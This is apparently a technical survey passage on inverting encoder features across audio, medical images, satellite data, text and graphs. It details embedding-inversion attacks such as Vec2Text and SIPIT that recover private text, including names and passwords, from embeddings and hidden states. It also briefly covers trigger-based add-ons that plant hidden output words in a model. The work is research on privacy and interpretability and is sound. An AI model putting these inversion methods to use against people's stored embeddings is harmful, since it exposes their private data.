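The main comparison was with Lasso, a standard method that looks for a signal made of as few waves as possible. When A was random, the generator matched Lasso's accuracy on the drum beat with as few as a quarter of the measurements. Its advantage depended on having few measurements. For the carbon monoxide readings, it was the most accurate method with fewer than 50 of a possible 1,024 measurements, but another method was more accurate above 200. In one example with a sliding tone, the generator filled in missing values with an error of 0.48, compared with 1.8 for Lasso and about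 14 for two common interpolation methods.

Ravula and Dimakis argue that the generator must do more than favour low frequencies, because otherwise Lasso would have been more accurate. Their results for the sliding tone support this, but their results for speech do not. In one test, y contained the strengths of a random selection of the waves that make up the signal, and Lasso left the unmeasured waves at zero. For speech, Lasso was slightly more accurate than the generator at all five measurement levels, so the generator's estimates of the missing waves were no better than setting them to zero.

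The method also needed careful tuning, which Ravula and Dimakis call the key challenge. They combined a total variation penalty, a penalty on large weights and early stopping. They chose the learning rate, the momentum and the strengths of the two penalties by grid search, then kept these fixed for every signal. They ran 300 steps for removing noise and 3,000 for every other task. Someone with a new kind of sensor would probably have to repeat some of this tuning, and would need signals with known answers.

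### Inverting audio encoders

A direct search can invert an audio encoder without any of these priors, but people may not recognise the result. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for sounds that matched a recording's features at successive layers of two networks trained to recognise 793 words. They then asked people to name the word in each sound. People did very badly on sounds that matched only a deep layer, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

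The sounds had the right features for the network, so the network and the listeners evidently rely on different properties of speech. The test also scores each listener's answer as the right word or a wrong one, so nobody has to judge how natural a sound is.

Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, used a pretrained generator to compare four encoders:

- **VGGish** is an older sound classifier. It processes about a second at a time.
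- **CLAP** learned to match sounds with written descriptions, as CLIP did with images.
- **ConvNeXt** is a more recent sound classifier, based on the image network of the same name.
- **EnCodec** learned to compress audio and rebuild it. It serves as a control, because its features must contain most of the recording.

They adapted Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model that makes sound from text descriptions, separately for each encoder:

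1. Run a five-second music clip through the frozen encoder to get a sequence of feature vectors.
2. Use a learned linear layer to convert each vector to 768 numbers, the format that the generator normally receives from its text encoder.
3. Continue training the generator to remove noise from a compressed code of the clip, with the features in place of text.
4. For a new clip, start from random noise, take 150 denoising steps and decode the result into stereo sound.

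Glytsos and McFee started the linear layer's weights close to zero so that the unfamiliar input wouldn't disrupt the generator early in training. They also made each moment of the output depend only on features from about the same time in the clip. The training set had 219,810 songs, none by artists in the test set.

Their main test was retrieval. They compared the compressed code of each reconstruction with the codes of all 26,367 test clips and recorded how often the true source ranked first or in the top ten. As a looser test, they had a music-tagging network choose ten tags each for the source and the reconstruction, and calculated the share that matched. The second column follows from the sizes they report.

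| Features | Numbers per clip | Source first | Source in first ten | Tags shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.733 |
| CLAP, whole clip | 512 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.751 |
| CLAP, one second at a time | 2,560 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.771 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | about 13,000 | 0.094 | 0.201 | 0.799 |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept apart | about 90,000 | 0.352 | 0.539 | 0.812 |
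| EnCodec | 96,000 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.847 |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Even VGGish's score of 0.004 is about 100 times what guessing would give. Its reconstructions tended to have instruments and texture similar to the source's, but the wrong notes or timing.

The clearest result comes from comparing the two ConvNeXt rows, which use the same encoder and differ only in whether its features keep seven frequency positions separate or average them. Averaging reduced the share of sources ranked first from 0.352 to 0.094. Much of what a user cannot recover from the averaged features was therefore still in the network one step earlier.

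Differences between encoders are harder to explain. Glytsos and McFee note that the encoders' ranking fits their training objectives, since rebuilding a sound requires more detail than classifying it. But the ranking also follows the number of features almost exactly. EnCodec and ConvNeXt with separate frequencies are the best pair for isolating the effect of the objective, because they have similar numbers of features. EnCodec did far better, but it also receives stereo sound and updates its features every 6.7 milliseconds instead of every third of a second.

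The control shows how much the shared generator loses. Every source ranked first with EnCodec's own decoder, but about one in ten did not with the shared generator. Most of those sources were not in the top ten, so some reconstructions must have failed badly. The average similarity between the codes of source and reconstruction was 0.47 with the shared generator and 0.89 with EnCodec's decoder. The shared generator probably lowers the scores for the other encoders too, by an unknown amount.

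A 512-number CLAP vector might be unique to its recording even if the generator can't turn it back into that recording, so low retrieval does not mean that the features fail to identify the clip. Re-encoding the reconstruction would show whether it has the right CLAP features despite sounding different, but Glytsos and McFee do not report this check.

The tag scores need a baseline, but the paper gives no figure for unrelated clips. If two unrelated instrumental clips typically share six tags out of ten, 0.733 is a modest result. *Sound reconstruction from human brain activity via a generative model* (Park, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading such a score can be. The spectrogram values predicted from brain scans mostly correlated above 0.5 with the true values, yet identifying the sound a person had heard from these spectrograms was only slightly more accurate than chance.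 The predictions apparently captured changes common to the whole spectrogram but little of the pattern within it.

Although the generator was already trained, adapting it for each version of the features took about 36 hours on four GPUs, or 144 GPU-hours. The six versions took about 860 GPU-hours in total.

### Why the audit has no singing

Stable Audio Open was trained on instrumental music and sound effects. Glytsos and McFee expected it to do badly on singing, so they used Demucs to remove the vocals from every song before running the encoders. Otherwise, a voice could have been missing from a reconstruction because of the generator's training, not because the encoder's features lacked it. The Cityscapes masks had posed the same problem for RCDM, but Glytsos and McFee changed the inputs instead of retraining the generator.

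This makes the comparison fairer, but the results apply only to music without voices. Glytsos and McFee suggest being careful about sharing features of sensitive recordings, and voices are often the most sensitive part. Because of the choice of generator, the audit can't show whether CLAP's features would reveal who was singing or what the words were.

The generator also adds detail that some encoders could not have captured. VGGish receives mono audio at 16,000 samples per second, which contains no frequencies above 8,000 Hz, while the generator always produces stereo audio at 44,100 samples per second. Any frequencies above 8,000 Hz or differences between left and right in a VGGish reconstruction must therefore come from the generator.

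### Tissue slides

Specialist images seem closer to photographs than sound or sensor data do, because neighbouring pixels are still related and convolutions still work. The difficulties are finding a generator and judging the images it produces.

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of stained tissue. In *PixCell* (2025), Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate images of such slices from the features of UNI-2h, a self-supervised encoder that represents each 256 × 256-pixel patch with 1,536 numbers. They used features rather than captions because no large collection of captioned tissue images exists. *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023) had already used this approach for tissue and satellite images.

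PixCell is designed to make synthetic images for research, but its generator does the same job as RCDM's, so its results are also evidence about what the encoder keeps. The training set had 30.8 million large patches from 69,184 slides. The first of three training stages alone processed 480 million small patches on 16 GPUs, and few laboratories that want to inspect an encoder have the resources to repeat this training.

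Yellapragada and colleagues compared 10,000 patches generated by PixCell with their sources, using three encoders other than UNI-2h. The average cosine similarities were 0.70, 0.83 and 0.89, and PixCell scored higher than two earlier generators with all three encoders. Using other encoders is good practice, but the scores are hard to interpret because some encoders represent all tissue fairly similarly, and the study gives no similarity for unrelated patches. One of the earlier generators scored 0.76 with the encoder that gave PixCell 0.89.

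Yellapragada and colleagues got a clearer result from an experiment with another purpose, in which they added a ControlNet that takes a map of where the cells should be. They expected the features to set the general appearance and the map to set the layout. When the map differed greatly from the patch that supplied the features, the generated image didn't follow the map accurately. They conclude that the features also contain some information about the number and position of cells. Readers can check the mismatch without any knowledge of pathology by comparing the cells in the image with those on the map. However, the conclusion is based on a few displayed examples, and the ControlNet may have been too weak in those cases. Counting cells across many generated patches would settle the question.

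The generator had trained only on slides with the standard pink and purple stain. When it received features from slides with a different stain, its images still followed the colours and content of those slides. This suggests that the stain's appearance came from the features, as the colour of the blue apple did.

*GESTALT* (2026) extends the approach by predicting the features of a tissue image from measurements of gene activity, then using a pretrained generator to produce the image. The brain-reconstruction pipelines had the same structure, so the same controls (scrambled inputs and missing categories) would be valuable here.

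### X-rays and brain scans

Researchers have also tried to reuse generators trained on photographs. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) passed 1,000 chest X-rays through the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The rebuilt images preserved ribs and medical devices well, and a medical classifier computed nearly the same features from them as from the originals, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Small printed labels in the corner became unreadable in almost every image.

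A reconstruction made with this version of Stable Diffusion would therefore have unreadable labels even if the encoder had recorded them perfectly. Running the original image through the compression step alone is a quick control for any method that uses such a generator. The compressor also matters for tissue images. Yellapragada and colleagues chose the one from Stable Diffusion 3 because it rebuilt tissue patches more accurately than an earlier version, at 31.8 decibels compared with 26.9.

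Expertise only partly protects against a convincing error. In *Context Encoding Chest X-rays*, Belli, Sogancioglu and colleagues (2018) trained a network on healthy X-rays to fill in a missing square in the centre of an image. In half of the trials, an expert could not tell the reconstructed images from real ones. The network fills the square with healthy tissue, so Belli and colleagues use the difference from the real image to find disease. In feature inversion, the same behaviour would be harmful, because a generator trained mostly on healthy patients could replace a tumour with normal lung, and the result might look right even to a radiologist.

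*Chest X-Rays Image Classification from beta-Variational Autoencoders Latent Features* (2021) trained a decoder for each of five frozen X-ray classifiers, after compressing each classifier's features into 100 or 200 numbers. It used reconstruction for training, with the aim of producing better features for classification, and did not use it to study the original encoders.

Some of the strongest evidence about what brain-scan features contain comes from matching and prediction tests, without reconstructed images. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features of one scan could be matched to another scan of the same patient. In one dataset, the right patient ranked first up to 99% of the time, although the encoders had not been trained to identify people. The features also predicted the patient's recorded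 sex with 91% to 96% accuracy. These results show that the features contain information about individuals. Anyone can understand the scores, but they don't show which parts of the brain make the match possible, which a faithful reconstruction might.

### Satellite images and heart recordings

A satellite image often has more channels than a screen can show. Some encoders take ten bands from the Sentinel-2 satellites, including infrared, and radar satellites add measurements that have no natural colour. A reconstruction can look perfect in red, green and blue while its infrared bands are wrong, so a study has to report the error for each band.

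Some satellite encoders come with decoders. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google model, describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the model was trained with decoders that rebuild many kinds of record from those numbers, including optical images, radar, surface temperature and height. Such decoders remove the need for a pretrained generator, but they mainly show the information that training required the encoder to keep.

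*LEPA* (2026) used reconstruction to test a common way of handling satellite features. Prithvi-EO-2.0, another satellite encoder, produces one vector for each patch of an image. When the researchers rotated the grid of vectors and reconstructed the image, the patches moved to their new places but their contents did not turn, so each vector evidently records the orientation of its patch's contents. When they averaged neighbouring vectors, the reconstruction made no sense, and they warn against assuming that an average can represent a larger area.

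The rotation result is convincing, because each patch came back clearly and in its original orientation. The averaging result is weaker evidence about the features, because the decoder had trained on the vectors of single patches and an average was an unfamiliar input. ResNet-50 classifies photographs from averaged features, so an average can be useful even when it is hard to turn into a picture. Testing a classifier on the averaged satellite features would show directly whether they are useful.

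*DiffusionSat* (2023) adapts Stable Diffusion to satellite images and reports that the resulting model sometimes invents details when reconstructing an image from incomplete data. An invented road is harder to notice than an extra leg on a dog, because most viewers don't know whether the road exists.

There is least evidence on inversion for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. A standard recording has 12 channels that measure the same heartbeat from different directions, so a realistic reconstruction has to keep them consistent. *CADENCE* (2026) studied an ECG encoder without inverting it. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in this case one with 8,192 entries. Removing the entries linked to a condition selectively changed the predictions of models that used the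 features. This shows which parts of the features matter for a diagnosis, but not what two recordings with the same features might look like. There is little more evidence for microscopy, because Bordes and colleagues inverted cell images using a generator trained on ordinary photographs.

A reader with no medical training could judge an ECG reconstruction by checking a known quantity, such as the heart rate. An unusual recording makes the best test, as with the cow on the beach. If the reconstruction of a recording at 140 beats a minute also shows 140, and the features of a slower recording produce a slower rate, the rate must have come from the features.

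## Text and other discrete data

Pixel search works because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Text can't change this way, because a language model receives *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token. A program can use gradients to adjust those vectors and reduce the feature mismatch, but the adjusted vectors usually don't match any token.

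Total variation has no counterpart in text either. Total variation and the Deep Image Prior both rely on neighbouring pixels in photographs usually having similar values, but the vector for "cat" need not be close to the vector for the word before it.

### Searching over mixtures of words

The usual workaround lets the search use mixtures of tokens and returns to real ones at the end. For each position in the text, the program keeps one score z_j for every token j in the vocabulary:

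1. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with the *softmax* function w_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k).
2. Give the model the weighted mix of token vectors, Σ w_j e_j.
3. Compute the feature mismatch, backpropagate it to the scores, and move them a small step downhill.
4. After many repetitions, pick the token with the highest score at each position.

Suppose the vocabulary is "cold", "warm" and "hot", with the one-number vectors 0, 0.5 and 1, and the encoder returns its input unchanged. The target is 1. Starting scores of zero, passed through a softmax, give each word a weight of one third, so the weighted average of the vectors is 0.5. Gradient descent raises the score of "hot" and lowers that of "cold". One large step changes the scores to −1, 0 and 1, the weights to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the average to 0.79. Further steps bring the average close to 1, and the program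 picks "hot".

Now suppose the target is 0.5, the vector for "warm". The starting mix already matches it exactly, so the search stops with all three words tied. A mix of half "cold" and half "hot" would also match, with no weight on "warm". The search can therefore find a mixture that matches the target and still return the wrong word. If it returns "cold", re-encoding that word reveals the error, because the result is 0 rather than 0.5.

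### Recovering text from noisy features

Onoo and colleagues used this method to repeat their noise experiments on three families of language model: BERT, GPT-2 and OPT. They added noise to the models' features for 64 web texts of up to 256 tokens, and ran each search for 10,000 steps. They scored the results by *token error rate*, the share of tokens that differ from the original.

Recovery was nearly perfect from the lower layers of BERT and one OPT model, even when noise moved the features by a correlation distance of 0.7. It was much worse from GPT-2 and some other OPT models, though still better than chance. In the vision models, layers with higher-dimensional features tended to tolerate more noise, but the language models didn't show this pattern. Onoo and colleagues leave the differences between the language models largely unexplained.

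The table gives the token error rates for one text, about a snowboarding contest in New Zealand, at four layers of BERT.

| Layer | No noise | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

At layer 9, reconstructing the text from clean features gave a worse result than reconstructing it from slightly noisy ones. Noise can't add information about the text, so the search caused at least some of the errors in the reconstruction from clean features.

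The method does not select for fluent language, which makes many of its errors easy to spot. For example, one reconstruction began "tangled new zealand welcomes". But at layer 9 the method reconstructed "black yeti" as "white yeti", an error that a reader without the original would not notice.

### Inverters that guess and correct

Other methods train a language model to write the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, inverted *text embeddings*, which are single vectors that represent whole passages. Search systems store them so that they can find passages with similar meanings. The method, Vec2Text, needs only to submit texts to the encoder and see the resulting vectors:

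1. A trained model writes a first guess from the target embedding.
2. The encoder computes the embedding of the guess.
3. A second trained model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a corrected text.
4. The last two steps repeat up to 50 times. In the strongest version, the method tries several corrections each time and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

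The table gives results for GTR, an open encoder, and for an OpenAI encoder, on texts like those used in training.

| Encoder and average length | Method | Exact matches | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | First guess | 0% | 0.91 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 corrections | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI, 32 tokens | Same | 60.9% | 0.99 |
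| OpenAI, 81 tokens | Same | 8.0% | 0.99 |

Correction greatly improves accuracy, but accuracy still falls sharply for longer texts. The last four rows have the same cosine similarity, although the share of exact matches ranges from 8% to 92%. A near match on the re-encoding check is therefore weak evidence that the words are right.

A fluent inverter can also fill gaps with likely words, as an image decoder fills in grass. Morris and colleagues' test on hospital notes helps to rule this out for names, because the real names had been replaced with fake ones. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names, and because it was trained on Wikipedia passages, it could hardly have guessed them from the rest of the note. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) replicated the main results in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered some passwords too.

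Vec2Text has had mixed results on newer encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted it to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The adapted attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly but only 24.5% of general ones. Elaasar and Lopes warn that results from one attack can't rank encoders by how much they reveal.

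Later attacks need less preparation. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), ALGEN requires only a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text requires no training, though it must query the encoder.

Adding noise to the embeddings is a simple defence against inversion. At one noise level, Morris and colleagues found that search quality fell by only 2%, while the overlap between reconstructed and original phrases fell to 13% of its former value. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion failed on embeddings that pooled blocks of four tokens, and attributes this to the pooling. Both of its experiments also added noise, so they don't show how much the pooling contributed.

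### Why different prompts give different states

Vec2Text's failures could mean that different texts share an embedding or only that the inverter isn't good enough. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied mathematically whether texts share representations in models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2. At each position, such a model computes a vector called a *hidden state*. The paper proves that, with probability 1, no two different prompts give the same final hidden state at the last token, which means that the map from prompts to these states is *injective*.

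The result is compatible with the null spaces of earlier sections because prompts form a finite set. In the one-pixel encoder, colour values in steps of 0.1 allow 1,331 colours. When red, green and blue had equal weights, 91 of these colours gave h = 0.5. With three weights drawn at random from a continuous range, all 1,331 colours will almost certainly give different values of h, because two colours share a value only if the weights satisfy one exact equation. The encoder still has a null space, but no two of the allowed colours differ by a change inside it.

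The proof extends this idea to a whole language model:

1. Take two different prompts s and s′, and let D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where r is the final hidden state at the last token and θ stands for all the model's weights.
2. The model combines sums, products, exponentials and other very smooth functions, so D is *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a non-zero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots.
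3. D isn't zero everywhere, because a person could choose weights that separate the prompts. For example, the model could copy the first token on which they differ to the last position.
4. Random starting weights therefore have probability 0 of making the two prompts collide. The number of pairs of prompts is finite, so this holds for all pairs together.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore has probability 0 of creating a collision.

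The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient descent. Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer, but notes that the result doesn't cover some common training practices, such as clipping large gradients and using low-precision numbers.

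The theorem also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can hold 12,288 bits, but specifying an arbitrary prompt of 1,024 tokens takes about 15,990 bits. Some long prompts must therefore share a rounded state. This count doesn't imply that two texts a person would write ever share one, because ordinary prose is much more predictable than arbitrary strings of tokens.

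Tests on real models suggest that such collisions are at least very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. They also extended the ten prompts with the closest states by every possible next token, and found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights at 4 bits caused none either. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead of the weights, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits.

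### Recovering the exact prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at all positions. It can work one token at a time because each state depends only on the current token and those before it. Suppose the vocabulary is again "cold", "warm" and "hot", and the prompt is "hot cold". SIPIT tries the three words in the first position and keeps "hot", because only its state matches the one given. It then tries "hot cold", "hot warm" and "hot hot", and keeps "hot cold" for the same reason.

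SIPIT tests candidate tokens one position at a time, so recovering 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes at most about a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take 10⁹⁴. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. It also tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens.

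GPT-2's poor scores in Onoo and colleagues' experiment are therefore not evidence that the model discards the text. Their search adjusted all positions at once and was subject to much larger noise.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a version that searches among continuous vectors and chooses a real token only once per position. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with standard settings, and 97.5% with more steps and more candidate tokens. SIPIT was more accurate and far faster. The most frequent errors involved common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whose vectors have many close neighbours. But common tokens also appear more often, so we can't conclude from the error count alone that they are harder to recover.

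When recovered prompts were re-encoded, the total mismatch with the target representation was about 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and roughly ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with an error. If the language model is injective, a perfect match identifies the original prompt, apart from rounding, which is not true of photographs. An attacker can therefore know that a recovered prompt is right without seeing the original.

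All of this requires the states at every position. In principle the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested trained inverters for Llama 3 using BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 100. Reconstructions from all the states scored 95, while those from one state scored between 6 and 13. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) proposes counting a model as invertible only if someone can find an inverse in practice.

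### Information the model keeps and information it uses

If a hidden state determines every word of the prompt, recovering a word from it can't show that the model selected that word as important. The theorem also holds for randomly initialised models, so being able to recover a word isn't evidence that the model has learned anything.

The output h of the one-pixel encoder with random weights identifies all 1,331 colours, but if the next layer only checks whether h is above 0.5, the network uses just one yes-or-no fact about the colour. To discover this, a researcher has to change h and observe the network's output. Replacing h with the value from another colour on the same side of 0.5 leaves that output unchanged, while a value from the other side changes it.

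A less direct approach is to ask which facts affect the state strongly. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, trained a decoder to generate many inputs for a given activation. They kept only those whose own activation f(x) was within a distance ε of the target z:

{ x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

If a fact varies freely within this set, it has little effect on the activation, even if an exact inversion could recover it.

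Huang and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the first layer, the activation at the letter encoded both which letter it was and how often it occurred. In the second layer, at the position where the model predicts the count, inputs with other letters but the same count also had activations within ε. The model had mostly removed the letter's identity by then. This result depends partly on ε, which the researchers adjusted until the inputs shared a clear concept.

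They then used *activation patching* to test whether the model relied on this path. They ran the model on a second string that differed in one letter and so had a different count, then copied selected activations from that run into the first one. Replacing the relevant output of either layer was enough to produce the entire change in the predicted count. Replacing the other layer's output as well had almost no further effect, as expected if the count travels along a single path. The copied activations came from a real input, so the test avoided artificial ones. The test shows what information the model uses for this task, but information that is irrelevant to one prediction may matter for another. Shu draws the same distinction, and therefore ran separate interventions on GPT-2's channels alongside the inversions.

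In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that produces activations close to a given direction, whether or not that direction came from an actual input. Anyone can check the text by running it through the original model. For the states of held-out passages, one attempt reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in a collection of 10 million tokens reached 0.60.

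The generator has its own biases. Eight attempts activated 89% of the features in a test dictionary, but the texts it generated for any one feature tended to resemble one another. Descriptions based on these texts covered 38% of the real passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from the collection.

Two of its experiments concern the difference between the information a representation keeps and the information the model uses. In the first, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the model a prompt that either told it to focus on a topic or merely mentioned the topic. The generated texts named the topic in 57.1% of cases after a mention and 23.8% after an instruction to focus. The researchers suggest that the method may pick up what is prominent in the prompt rather than what the model is focusing on.

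In the other, they trained small add-ons that made the model produce certain words after a trigger, then inverted the direction that each add-on wrote into the model. When the triggers were ordinary words, 85% of the generated texts contained one of the hidden output words. This is better evidence about what the model uses, because the add-on is known to change the model's behaviour through that direction.

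### Graphs, molecules and tables

A molecule can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. A search can give each possible edge a strength between 0 and 1, but it must eventually keep or drop each one. Rounding the strengths one by one can leave a carbon atom with five bonds when it normally forms four. A program can reject or repair such a molecule, but the repair rule then acts as a prior.

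Graph encoders can also give different graphs identical features, whatever their weights. Many of them update each node using only its own features and those of its neighbours. For example, a ring of six identical nodes and two separate rings of three such nodes are different graphs, but every node in both has two identical neighbours. Every node therefore has the same features at every layer, and no inversion method can tell the graphs apart from those features. The injectivity theorem for language models doesn't extend to these encoders, because no choice of weights separates the two graphs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* studies such invariances using inputs whose representations match.

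A reconstructed graph can match the original even when their edge lists differ, because renumbering the nodes changes the list but not the graph. Comparing drawings by eye is also unreliable, because moving one bond can turn a molecule into a different substance and few viewers would notice. A program can check whether the two graphs are identical and, if not, count the differences.

A table row mixes numbers with categories. A search can use softmax weights for the categories, but the fields must also be consistent with one another. A row that lists the city as Paris and the country as Japan is easy to reject, but a wrong income can look plausible. A decoder could score well by guessing typical values. If 90% of patients in a table don't have diabetes, always answering "no" is 90% accurate without using the features. A decoder's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of always guessing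 the most common value in each field. The best test cases are unusual rows, such as a young patient with a disease of old age.
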